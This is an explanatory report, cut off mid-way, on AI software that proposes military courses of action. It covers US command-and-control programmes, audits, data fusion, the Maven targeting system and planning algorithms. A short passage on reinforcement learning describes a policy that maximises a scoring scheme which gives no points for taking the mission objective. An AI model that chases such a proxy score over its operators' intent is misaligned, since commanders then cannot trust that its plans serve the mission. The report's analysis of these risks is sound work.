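# AI-generated courses of action in multi-domain military command: human-machine teaming, decision superiority and testing

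## Command and control across air, space, cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum

Military headquarters increasingly use software that combines reports from aircraft, satellites, computer networks and radio sensors and then proposes courses of action. A course of action (COA) is a possible plan for a mission that sets out who does what, where, when and with which means. Officers accept the proposal, change it or reject it. Artificial intelligence can help read the incoming data and draft the plans, and armed forces hope it will let commanders decide faster and better than an opponent. Most of the public evidence on whether it does, and most of the vocabulary, comes from the United States.

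The software supports command and control (C2), a much older activity. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines C2 in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The term is also commonly used for the people, procedures and systems that support the commander. Command is the authority of a named person to decide what a force will do, and that person answers for the result. Control involves tracking units, passing orders, noticing when the plan no longer fits events and adjusting. A commander can delegate much of the control to other people, and some of it to machines, but remains responsible.

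A short statement of commander's intent links the two. It gives the purpose of the operation and the result the commander wants, so that a captain who has lost radio contact and whose orders no longer fit the situation can still work out what to do.

In a large force, a staff of specialists in intelligence, operations, logistics, planning and communications studies the problem and offers options, and the commander chooses among them. For the US Air Force, much of this happens in air operations centres, headquarters whose staff plan, run and assess air operations. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, a RAND report for the Air Force (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), listed thirteen such centres, seven for regions of the world and six for functions such as airlift, space and cyber.

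Battle managers work closer to the fighting. They are officers or enlisted specialists who direct forces during an operation, often from a radar aircraft or a ground station, and prepare options for the commander when something unexpected happens. The US Defense Department treats battle management as a subset of C2 that covers managing activities based on commands and guidance from above.

### One rescue, four kinds of help

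Suppose an aircraft goes down at night, 150 kilometres inside hostile territory, and the pilot radios that she is alive. The commander wants to get her back before dawn without starting a wider fight.

Air forces supply helicopters to fetch her, fighters to escort them, a tanker to refuel them and a drone to watch the crash site. Satellites carry the navigation signals and much of the radio traffic, and one may photograph the roads enemy troops would use. A cyber unit might disrupt a network that passes warnings between air-defence posts. Electronic warfare, which means using, denying or protecting the radio and radar spectrum, could blind the radars along the route for a few critical minutes. The US military counts air, land, sea, space and cyberspace as domains, or spheres of operations. Electronic warfare affects all of them because forces in every domain depend on the same spectrum.

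These four kinds of help work on different timescales. An alert helicopter crew can take off within minutes. A commander has to wait for a low-orbit satellite's orbit to bring it overhead. Lingel and colleagues point out that gaining access to an opponent's network can take far longer than the three days in which an air operations centre normally plans. If nobody prepared the access before the crash, the cyber option is not available that night. Jamming works at once and stops when the jammer leaves. It can also drown out friendly radios, so planners have to protect the frequencies that the helicopters and the pilot need.

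The domains also differ in secrecy. Air operations centres work mainly with SECRET information. Space and cyber capabilities are often classified higher, and staff can discuss them only in special rooms and over separate channels. A battle manager may lack the clearance to know that a useful capability exists.

The authority to approve an action also varies by domain. The regional air commander can normally send the helicopters. A regional commander usually also holds authority over jamming and can delegate it within the rules of engagement. Space and cyber forces answer largely to other chains of command, chiefly US Space Command and US Cyber Command. Lingel and colleagues add that some space and cyber capabilities need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, and that cyber operations go through a legal review and may need the National Security Agency's permission to use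 its infrastructure. An air battle manager can therefore propose a space or cyber effect but cannot order one. This account relies on research from 2019, before the US Space Force existed. The Space Force has since put its own headquarters inside several regional commands, which shortens the chain of requests but gives the battle manager no new authority.

Planning software may put a cyber effect into the same plan as a tanker and helicopters, but the commander controls only the aircraft. The commander has to request the cyber effect from someone else, who may refuse or answer too late.

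### The five tests of a course of action

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* describes joint planning as working out how to use military means, in time and space, to reach objectives at an acceptable level of risk. A staff usually prepares more than one course of action, and US joint doctrine requires each to be adequate, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete.

An adequate plan would accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance. Dropping food and a radio to the pilot and keeping fighters overhead for a week would be inadequate, because she would still be there at dawn. A feasible plan fits the available time, space and resources. A plan is not feasible if its helicopters would run out of fuel on the way home or if it relies on a cyber effect that nobody has prepared.

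Acceptability is harder to determine. According to the *Military Dictionary*, an unofficial copy of the Defense Department's dictionary, an acceptable COA is proportional, worth the cost, consistent with the law of war, and militarily and politically supportable. Bombing every air-defence site within reach might clear the route, but it might also kill people who live nearby and start the war the commander hoped to avoid.

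The fourth test is whether the plans are distinguishable from one another. If the first option sends two helicopters up a valley at 0300 and the second sends the same two up the same valley at 0320, the commander has only one option, and the second fails the test. The final test is completeness, which requires a plan to cover who, what, where, when, how and why. A plan that specifies a route, a time and a helicopter crew is incomplete if it has no tanker crew and nobody to take over if the lead aircraft turns back.

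Software can apply some of the five tests better than others. Given good data, a program can check fuel and distance better than a tired staff officer. Acceptability depends on legal and political judgement, little of which is recorded in any database. A tool that generates ten plans in a few seconds may produce ten versions of the same plan, so the fourth test, distinguishability, matters more than it did when a staff could write only three.

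Joint doctrine is official advice, and the commander's judgement comes first in all situations, according to a notice in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*. The Air Force's planning course also differs from joint doctrine in its vocabulary, teaching "suitability" instead of "adequacy".

### Seven steps and 72 hours

Air University's *AY26 JC5520 Syllabus* sets out seven steps for getting from a problem to an order: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis and wargaming, COA comparison, COA approval, and writing the order. In wargaming, the staff play through their own action, the enemy's reaction and their counteraction, and refine the plan as weaknesses appear. They then compare the plans using criteria the commander has approved. NATO staffs have their own manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2019),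 which moved to a new edition in June 2026.

COA software performs the third step, and some programs also attempt the fourth and fifth. The software uses the mission analysis from the second step as input, so if the staff have misread the problem, it will quickly produce well-formed answers to the wrong question.

In an air operations centre, this planning follows a fixed schedule called the air tasking cycle, which nominally lasts 72 hours. A strategy division first sets the objectives and the effects it wants for a given day. Planners then develop targets from several intelligence sources, choose aircraft and munitions one to three days ahead, arrange tankers and surveillance, and have commanders, lawyers and coalition partners review the plan. The resulting air tasking order specifies what each unit will fly and when. Units receive it more than ten hours before execution so that crews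 can plan the details. The cycles overlap, so while one part of the centre runs today's order, others prepare the orders for the next two days.

Coordination meetings take up much of the 72 hours. Lingel and colleagues do not consider this time wasted, because staff use the meetings to manage risk and limit harm to civilians. The method suits steady campaigns against fixed targets but works poorly against a fast opponent, and they give the example of an adversary who can reach its objectives in 60 hours. They also report that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 79 per cent of the planned points of impact were against targets chosen outside the cycle. The air force coped by sending up aircraft before it had targets for them, which was less efficient and added risk. The imagined rescue would also fall outside the cycle, so it would go to the centre's combat operations division, where a small cell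 handles unplanned targets mostly by hand.

The tools make this slower. RAND's researchers found more than 40 applications in the standard air operations centre, spread over three to ten networks. The two most widely installed kinds, a chat program and ordinary office software, had no interface with the rest. Staff read from one screen and typed into another, which American officials call "swivel chair" analysis.

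### From JADC2 to CJADC2

The Defense Department responded in 2019 with Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a concept to guide what the services bought rather than a single system. In January 2020 it chartered a team from across the department to coordinate the work. The Army contributed Project Convergence, the Navy contributed Project Overmatch and the Air Force contributed the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS). ABMS had begun as a successor to an ageing radar aircraft and grew into a network meant to let dispersed headquarters share the work of command and control.

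Progress was slow. In January 2023, GAO reported that the department had broad goals but had not decided which existing systems would contribute or what it still needed to develop. Defense One's *Air Force 'Needs to Do More' to Address JADC2 Concerns, GAO Says* (2023) reported that the Air Force had improved its planning but had not yet delivered any capabilities.

Later that year the department added "Combined" to the name, making it CJADC2. In American usage, "joint" refers to several US services and "combined" to several allies. *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) reports that Margie Palmieri, then deputy head of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, described the change as a signal about fighting alongside partners. In February 2024 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced a "minimum viable" version. *Pentagon achieves 'minimum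 viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) traces it to a series of experiments run by the digital and AI office.

The early goal was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this as unrealistic and unhelpful. An October 2024 requirements document replaced that goal with twelve functions. The fifth is to generate relevant courses of action and select the best ones, so COA generation is now an official requirement of American C2. GAO's summary of that function does not specify whether a person or a program makes the selection.

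### What the auditors found missing

GAO published its main review of CJADC2 in April 2025, six years into the effort. The Defense Department had requested more than $1.4 billion for it in that fiscal year alone. GAO found no framework to guide spending or measure progress. Officials at several combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, could not explain how their projects fitted into CJADC2. Units that ran successful experiments had no regular way to share what they had learned. No one the auditors spoke to knew of any organization working on several of the largest obstacles, especially the over-classification of data. Some obstacles are outside US control. For example, the United States cannot put Australia and Japan on the same network if they have no agreement to share data with each other, even if each has an agreement with the United States.

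The same review also includes favourable reports. US Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from the experiments. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials believed better AI could raise the number to 5,000. Both figures come from the organisations concerned, and both measure the number of targets, not whether they were the right ones. A more modest result bears directly on COAs. After engineers joined two data systems, planners could see at once whether supplies would support a proposed plan, so they could test its feasibility sooner than when they had to piece the answer together from documents and slides.

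GAO recommended that the department develop a framework with measures of progress, create a way to share lessons, and fully assess the obstacles. The department agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the first, arguing that its process for managing related programmes as a group would serve that purpose as it matured. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open.

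Later reviews reached similar conclusions on narrower subjects. In DoD OIG's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025), the Defense Department's inspector general found progress in sharing data with allies, but over separate networks, whereas the strategy calls for systems that every approved partner can see and act on. In August 2026, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) examined the Army's new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control. The auditors asked the Army for a detailed fielding schedule and an estimate of total cost, and the department agreed to both. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that by September the Army was already equipping a whole corps with the prototype, after two divisions had experimented with it for more than a year. All of these reviews deal with management, cost and connection,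 and none measured whether commanders who had the new tools made better decisions.

The United States still used the label CJADC2 in April 2026, when *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (The Watch, 2026) presented it as a cornerstone of work with allies. Other powers have comparable efforts, but much less about them is public. NATO maintains common data-sharing standards, called Federated Mission Networking, and in 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System, an American data-fusion and targeting product. Britain plans a Digital Targeting Web to link its sensors, headquarters and weapons. China's counterpart is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) described as either China's own version of CJADC2 or a countermeasure to it.

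## Data fusion: one picture from many sources

Before planners can route the rescue helicopters, they need to know where the enemy's radars and jammers are, where friendly aircraft are, and how old each position report is. No single sensor supplies all of that. Data fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where. Hall and Llinas, in *Multisensor Data Fusion*, give the usual reason for doing this, which is that several sensors together support more specific conclusions than one alone. For example, a ground radar may locate an aircraft to within a hundred metres but reveal little about its type, while a receiver that picks up the aircraft's own radar may identify the type but give only a rough direction. Combining the two reports gives both the aircraft's type and its position.

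The Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research committee whose role Llinas, Bowman and colleagues describe, produced a standard scheme for dividing up the work. The version in Steinberg and Bowman's *Revisions to the JDL Data Fusion Model* has ascending levels for raw signals, single objects, situations and likely impact, plus a level for managing the process itself. A radar pulse belongs at the bottom level, and the missile launcher that the radar serves belongs one level up. Four launchers around a command vehicle form a situation, and their threat to tonight's flight is an impact. Software that proposes courses of action works mostly from the upper levels, so an error lower down carries through into the plan.

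### From a report to a symbol on a map

The software first ingests reports as they arrive, storing them where it can search them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists sensor reports, imagery, weather, supply records, briefing slides, military chat and social media among the inputs. The software then converts the data to common formats, because one source may give heights in feet and another in metres, or one may use local time and another Greenwich time. A one-hour error in a time stamp misplaces a lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour by 60 kilometres.

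Sources also use different names. One message may refer to an SA-6, another to a 2K12 Kub and a third to a "mobile SAM". The first two are the NATO and Russian names for the same surface-to-air missile system, and the third may be another sighting of it. The designers therefore need a shared vocabulary of objects, properties and relations, with a rule that maps each source's terms onto it. People have to build and update this vocabulary. RAND's *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* advises the US Air Force to curate its datasets and knowledge representations and to attach the right metadata, such as a record's source and time.

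The software must next work out which reports concern the same object. Bar-Shalom, in *Target tracking and data fusion*, explains that a measurement may come from the target of interest, another target, clutter or a false alarm. A tracking program typically predicts where each known object should be by now, draws a region of uncertainty around the prediction, and checks which new reports fall inside it. When two vehicles pass close together, each report may fit either vehicle's track. The program can choose the likelier pairing or keep both possibilities open until more reports arrive. Planners will miss a launcher if the program mistakenly merges two into one, and will plan against a launcher that doesn't exist if it splits one into two.

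After matching the reports, the software estimates the object's state: its position, speed, heading and type. Suppose one sensor places a vehicle 10.0 kilometres along a road with a typical error of 0.1 kilometres, and another places it at 10.3 kilometres with a typical error of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each measurement by the inverse square of its error, so the first counts four times as much as the second:

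(4 × 10.0 + 1 × 10.3) ÷ 5 = 10.06 kilometres

The typical error falls to about 0.09 kilometres, slightly less than with the better sensor alone. For a moving vehicle, the software repeats the calculation with each new report. Between reports the uncertainty grows, because the driver may have turned or stopped. Bar-Shalom treats working out an estimate's accuracy as part of tracking, along with making the estimate.

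The software then attaches a confidence and a time to the estimate and displays it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that AI classifiers can give a wrong label with high confidence. A "90 per cent" beside a label is informative only if someone has checked that such labels are correct about nine times in ten under similar conditions. The map can also mislead, because a symbol looks the same whether its position is accurate to within ten metres or ten kilometres, unless the designer shows the difference.

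### Radar, satellites, radio and computer networks

A radar refreshes its tracks every few seconds and measures distance well, but hills and the horizon block it, and it may not distinguish one type of aircraft from another. A satellite image can show exactly what stood in a field at 2110, but the next pass may be hours away, and by then a launcher in the image could have driven a long way in any direction. The software has to widen the uncertainty around the launcher's position with every minute. Otherwise the map will show the launcher at a precise position that it may have left.

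Radio emissions often reveal the type of transmitter. A single receiver usually gives only its direction, so analysts need a second receiver, or a moving one, to locate the transmitter where the bearings cross. The operator can switch the transmitter off, so silence is weak evidence that it has gone.

Network alerts are the hardest to put on a map. An alert concerns an account, a machine or a network address, and linking that address to a building or military unit takes an often shaky inference. Its time stamp may show when defenders noticed an intrusion, weeks after it began. If the display shows the alert as a symbol beside a live radar track, a battle manager may trust both equally.

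### Counting the same report twice

Suppose analysts know of a transmitter near the helicopters' route and put the odds that it is a jammer at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. A drone then reports a signal that jammers produce four times as often as the other transmitters in the area. The rule for updating odds is to multiply them by that ratio, so they rise to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. A second report of equal strength arrives from a ground station. If the two reports are independent, the calculation is:

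1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is 80 per cent

Two reports are independent here if, whatever the transmitter really is, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Now suppose the second report is an intelligence summary that repeats the drone's report. It adds no evidence, so the right multiplier is 1 and the probability should stay at 50 per cent. Software that treats the summary as a new sighting will show 80 per cent. If the drone's one observation arrives five times and the software counts every copy, the odds reach 256 to 1, or 99.6 per cent.

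Many real cases fall in between. Two analysts who study the same recording are both exposed to its flaws, but they may catch each other's mistakes. If the second analyst's report has a multiplier of 2, the probability is 67 per cent.

A commander might send another drone to look if the estimate is 50 per cent, but at 80 per cent might send the helicopters round by a longer valley, using fuel they need for the journey home. The main protection against counting one observation more than once is to keep a record of where each report came from, through every conversion and summary. When that record is missing, engineers can use cautious rules that assume the reports overlap, though these also discount some genuine confirmation. Connecting more networks makes the problem worse, because one observation can then reach the same headquarters by more routes.

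### Consistent, true and current

Officers often speak of a common operating picture, in which every headquarters sees the same map. The picture is then consistent across headquarters, but it can still misidentify objects, show them in the wrong place or be out of date.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give an example from air planning. Staff at different commands keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and the lists come to differ. If one command moves a building to the no-strike list and another works from an old copy, the second may kill civilians or attack friendly troops. A shared database would fix this by giving everyone the same list. But if nobody had recorded that the building changed hands two years ago, every headquarters would see the same outdated entry. The section on automation bias discusses the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where the age of target data became an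 issue. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also expect staff to cross-check less once they believe the software has already done it. An opponent who deceives the sensors can make the shared picture false even when it is consistent and current.

### Maven Smart System

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments as examples of AI decision-support systems outside the United States. Far more is public about the American Maven Smart System, which the data-integration company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had more cameras recording video than trained analysts to watch it. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018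 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place soon afterwards.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps turned the software into a targeting tool. The first experiment, in August 2020, went poorly. Developers and soldiers then worked in 90-day cycles tied to exercises, including a series called Scarlet Dragon, and at least 21 companies took part. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers and collected complaints. Soldiers sometimes switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, which suggests that at least this group was checking the output.

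Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version in 2024. CSIS takes the figure from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and adds that the number has since grown significantly. These sources are feeds, and several may carry the same original observation.

Computer-vision models search drone and satellite images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets on the user's screen. An analyst confirms or rejects each label. The user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, send the order and watch the result. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this by moving detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project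 Maven, recalled spending 97 per cent of the time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Probasco says the system limits what each user sees by role and clearance, which helped NATO members join a 2023 exercise. CSIS describes the screen in detail but not the method for matching reports, so an outsider cannot judge how well Maven avoids counting one observation twice.

Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Users can ask questions in plain English, query uploaded documents and build assistants for particular jobs, and another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may release to allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that LLMs can also find patterns across thousands of detections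 and help analysts develop possible courses of action. These tools are useful, but if a fluent summary leaves out the source and time of a report, the next reader cannot tell whether the report is new. The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and the section on testing covers the replacement.

### From experiment to programme of record

The Army developed its version of Maven largely with temporary, experimental funding. In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A programme of record is a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Feinberg also put the Army in charge of the contracts and promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability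 for performance. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion platform, the Joint Fires Network.

The public record does not make clear whether the department met the deadline. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still referred to a directive to make Maven a programme of record, not to a completed change. The office responsible for Maven had just become the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order renamed AI throughout the government. Its spokespeople would not confirm who was directing the programme, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of clear accountability.

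Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September, after the war with Iran had begun. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the units it covers. An account holder may plan strikes all day or log in once a month, so these totals are a poor guide to how far commanders rely on the system.

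### Who measured the gains

The best-known claims about Maven's performance rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a 2003 targeting cell that drew on more than 2,000 | Probasco | Interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and attendance at one exercise |
| Computer vision makes targeting ten times faster, and LLMs add a further fivefold gain | An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, in Manson's book | The official's own estimate, as CSIS relay it |
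| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before | CSIS | Number of targets, set against earlier capacity |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley, as Harper reports | Number of targets, with no comparison |

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 has been repeated most widely. Probasco wrote that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. Her paper was about how the Army developed the software, and she deliberately left out its details and use. The 20 people worked in exercises rather than in a war, and satellites, networks and weapons had improved in the intervening twenty years, so the software cannot account for the whole difference. The two totals may also not cover the same jobs, because the larger one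 includes supporting staff and the smaller covers only the cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, but CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. A large saving in labour is credible, but the comparison does not show that Maven reduced labour a hundredfold.

Stanley's wartime figure works out to about 340 targets a day. That pace also depended on how many aircraft and munitions were available and how many targets planners had prepared before the war. None of the four claims includes a count of wrong targets, so they cannot support CSIS's view that Maven speeds up decisions without losing rigour or judgement. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

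### The data that nobody can reach

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco asked what it would take to extend these gains to supplying artillery units with ammunition and running the 72-hour air tasking cycle, two other staff jobs. They concluded that access to data is a bigger obstacle than software. Delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS already solve similar scheduling problems, with tools that the armed forces would have to adapt. Unlike the Air Force, these companies have a current record of their own vehicles, stocks and staff in one place.

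In one example, a target calls for four long-range cruise missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two available pilots. Pilots need a specific qualification to use that missile, and the squadron keeps those records in its own files. The plan looks feasible on the screen, but someone has to contact the squadron to find out whether both pilots are qualified.

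Over the past two decades the US military has become much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of its own units. It has made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, lorry drivers, spare parts and the condition of aircraft. Units tend to treat such records as local administration, and the people responsible for them worry that outsiders will misread them or find mistakes. Some of those worries are fair, because the Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and connecting them to Maven would spread their errors. A Pentagon review called for a common data strategy twenty years ago, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth again ordered every part of the department to catalogue its data and open up access to it.

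The CSET finding is a judgement based on case studies, not a trial. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco drew on doctrine, earlier research, conversations at military commands and their own experience, and the tools they propose do not yet exist. Their estimate that software could cut one stage of air planning from 12–18 hours to a few hours is therefore a forecast. But Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, has described much the same weakness. He said in September 2026 that the department was very good at tactical uses of its data but not at connecting its supply chains. By then he was extending Maven to logistics, readiness and budgets, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*, which also reports that the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of the department's own munitions.

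## How software generates courses of action

According to CSIS's summary, Palantir's documentation lists AI-enabled deliberate planning among Maven's capabilities. This is harder than comparing aircraft for a single strike, because planners have to decide whether an object is worth acting on, who could deal with it, and in what order everyone moves. Before a company can write software for this, someone has to work out which decisions a staff makes.

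### Thirteen decisions in battle management

Colonel Jonathan Zall developed the US Air Force's Transformational Model for Decision Advantage in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides C2 into 52 subfunctions, each consisting of a decision and the information needed to make it. Thirteen belong to battle management and the rest to battle command, battle planning and battle analysis.

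Air Force analysts could record how headquarters in the Pacific and Europe worked, but had no way to judge whether they worked well. Companies were also demonstrating tools built on flawed or outdated ideas of battle management. Officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* feared that such tools would only help commanders make bad decisions faster. Zall's team therefore developed the model to try to describe the decisions any headquarters must make, regardless of its rank structure, layout or displays.

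Three of the thirteen decisions form a sequence that ends in a course of action. Suppose that, in the rescue scenario, a drone detects an unknown transmitter beside the helicopters' route.

"Perceive actionable entity" is the decision whether an object of interest should become a target. Here the battle manager must judge whether the transmitter is probably a jammer and whether it threatens the flight enough to justify acting.

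A solicitation to industry on the procurement site BidNet Direct defines "match effectors" as finding the units, agencies, platforms or weapons, alone or in packages, that "potentially can and may" achieve an effect, and ranking them. "May" seems to cover permission as well as ability, since the software also has to compare each option with operational limits. A cyber unit might be able to silence the transmitter but rank lower because nobody in the headquarters can order it to.

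"Generate battle courses of action" turns a match into a plan. The software might propose that a fighter jam the transmitter from 0255 to 0303 while the helicopters cross the ridge at 0257, with a second fighter ready in case the first turns back.

If the transmitter is actually a village's telephone mast, the matching software will still find a suitable jammer, and the COA software will still build a coherent schedule for using it.

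The Air Force wants a separate small program, a microservice, for each subfunction. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiments, told DefenseScoop that a company can design a tool for one of these decisions within a week. Some officers object that battle management is an art. Zall accepts that there is no "mathematical solution for war" (Brown, *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*), but he thinks calling it an art ends the conversation where engineers could contribute. He also told DefenseScoop that he was not sure the model had transformed Air Force modernisation yet. The model is best understood as a theory of how battle managers decide, which the service is testing while it buys software based on it. The COA function was first tested at Nellis Air Force Base in September 2024. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’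 experiment* (2026) reports that in later trials the best tools produced plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals. The next section examines those results.

The model specifies the decisions to be made but not the method for making them. Developers can choose from four main methods, each of which tends to fail in a different way.

### Rules and solvers: diverting three aircraft

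With rules and constrained optimisation, planners write down what a plan must satisfy and what they want to minimise, and a program called a solver finds the best plan that fits. Officers can read the rules and trace why the solver rejected an option. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that rule-based systems are transparent in this way and keep to doctrine. The three work for South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University.

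Suppose aircraft A, B and C cannot return to base and must divert. Field N has two free places and field S has one.

| Aircraft | Minutes to N | Minutes to S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 60 |
| C | 25 | 40 |

Choosing the shortest flight first can make the total flying time longer. A hurried officer might send A to N in 20 minutes and C to the other place there in 25, leaving B to fly for an hour to S, for a total of 105 minutes. Sending A to S instead adds five minutes to A's flight but frees a place at N for B, whose flight becomes 30 minutes shorter. This reduces the total to 80 minutes.

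Mathematicians call this an assignment problem. Let cᵢⱼ be the flying time of aircraft i to field j, let kⱼ be the number of places at field j, and let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if aircraft i goes to field j and 0 if it does not. The solver has to

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every aircraft i

Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ kⱼ for every field j

xᵢⱼ = 0 or 1

The first line adds up the flying time. The constraints require that each aircraft go to exactly one field and that no field exceed its capacity. With three aircraft, there are only three possible plans, few enough to compare by hand. With thirty aircraft and five fields, there are about 10²¹ combinations before capacity limits are applied, but standard algorithms find the best plan without trying them all. The problem is harder when choices depend on each other, for example when two aircraft need the same tanker at the same time. The solver may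 then return a good plan instead of the best one.

Now suppose that friendly jamming, meant to cover the rescue helicopters, also disables the landing aids at S until minute 30, and that no aircraft can wait in the air. A would arrive at minute 25 and be unable to land.

| Aircraft sent to S | Total minutes | Arrival at S | If S is closed until minute 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 25 | Fails |
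| C | 90 | 40 | Works |
| B | 105 | 60 | Works |

The repair takes one more line. If rⱼ is the minute at which field j opens, then

xᵢⱼ = 0 whenever cᵢⱼ < rⱼ

When S opens at minute 30, this rules out sending A there, so the solver assigns C instead, which adds ten minutes to the total. The hurried officer's clumsy plan would also have worked.

The solver correctly found the optimal 80-minute plan for the problem it was given, but that problem left out the jamming schedule, which came from another domain. An electronic-warfare cell might hold the schedule on a system that isn't connected to the one that manages airfields, or the schedule might be classified at a level the air planners cannot access. The planners would see nothing wrong on the screen, because a plan that omits a constraint looks as orderly as one that satisfies it.

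Planners can also give a solver the wrong goal. Total flying time weights all three aircraft equally. If C has fuel for only 35 minutes, the 90-minute plan fails too, leaving only the 105-minute plan, provided B can stay up for an hour. Usefully, a solver reports when no plan satisfies every constraint.

### Playing plans forward in a simulator

Searching through simulation can account for an enemy's reactions, which a table of flying times cannot. The software produces many candidate plans, perhaps by varying routes and timings, and simulates each one against an opponent. Because hits and breakdowns involve chance, it runs every plan many times and compares the average results. This can expose problems that develop over time, such as two flights reaching the same gap in the defences together.

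The averages are estimates. If a plan succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, the typical error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, so another plan that succeeds in 63 runs may be no better. When the software picks the top scorer out of thousands, it also tends to pick a plan that got lucky. More runs reduce both problems but don't correct faults in the simulator. For example, the software will still choose a plan that wins because the simulated enemy never looks north.

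Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Zhengzhou University in China show in *IFPV* how much the opponent matters. They object that the enemy in traditional simulators follows a fixed script, which can turn a test into one-sided target practice. In their own simulator, bombers and escorting fighters attack a command centre behind layers of air defence. Plans that the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for the easier setting succeeded every time when another language model, GLM-5, ran the defence. The success rate fell to 48 per cent when the defence used a model trained to predict where the attackers would go.

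### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulated battle repeatedly, receives points based on the results, and learns to favour the actions that earned them. This produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. A trained policy selects actions almost instantly, can keep adjusting its orders as the battle unfolds, and may find tactics that no one programmed.

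Such programs need extensive training before they can be used. US Army researchers trained one for a small simulated river crossing, which took 112,000 battles, or 70 million time steps spread over 35 parallel processes. War is likely to bring new weapons and different deployments, and Huang and colleagues warn that policies of this kind fit their training environment closely and may perform poorly after such changes.

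A policy is also trained to maximize the score it is given, which may differ from what the commander wants. The river-crossing scenario awarded 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. A unit that crossed and was then destroyed therefore added nothing to the net score, and neither did losing one friendly unit for each enemy unit destroyed. The mission was to seize an objective on the far side, but the published scoring rules give no separate points for taking it.

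### COA-GPT, from a game to Fort Irwin

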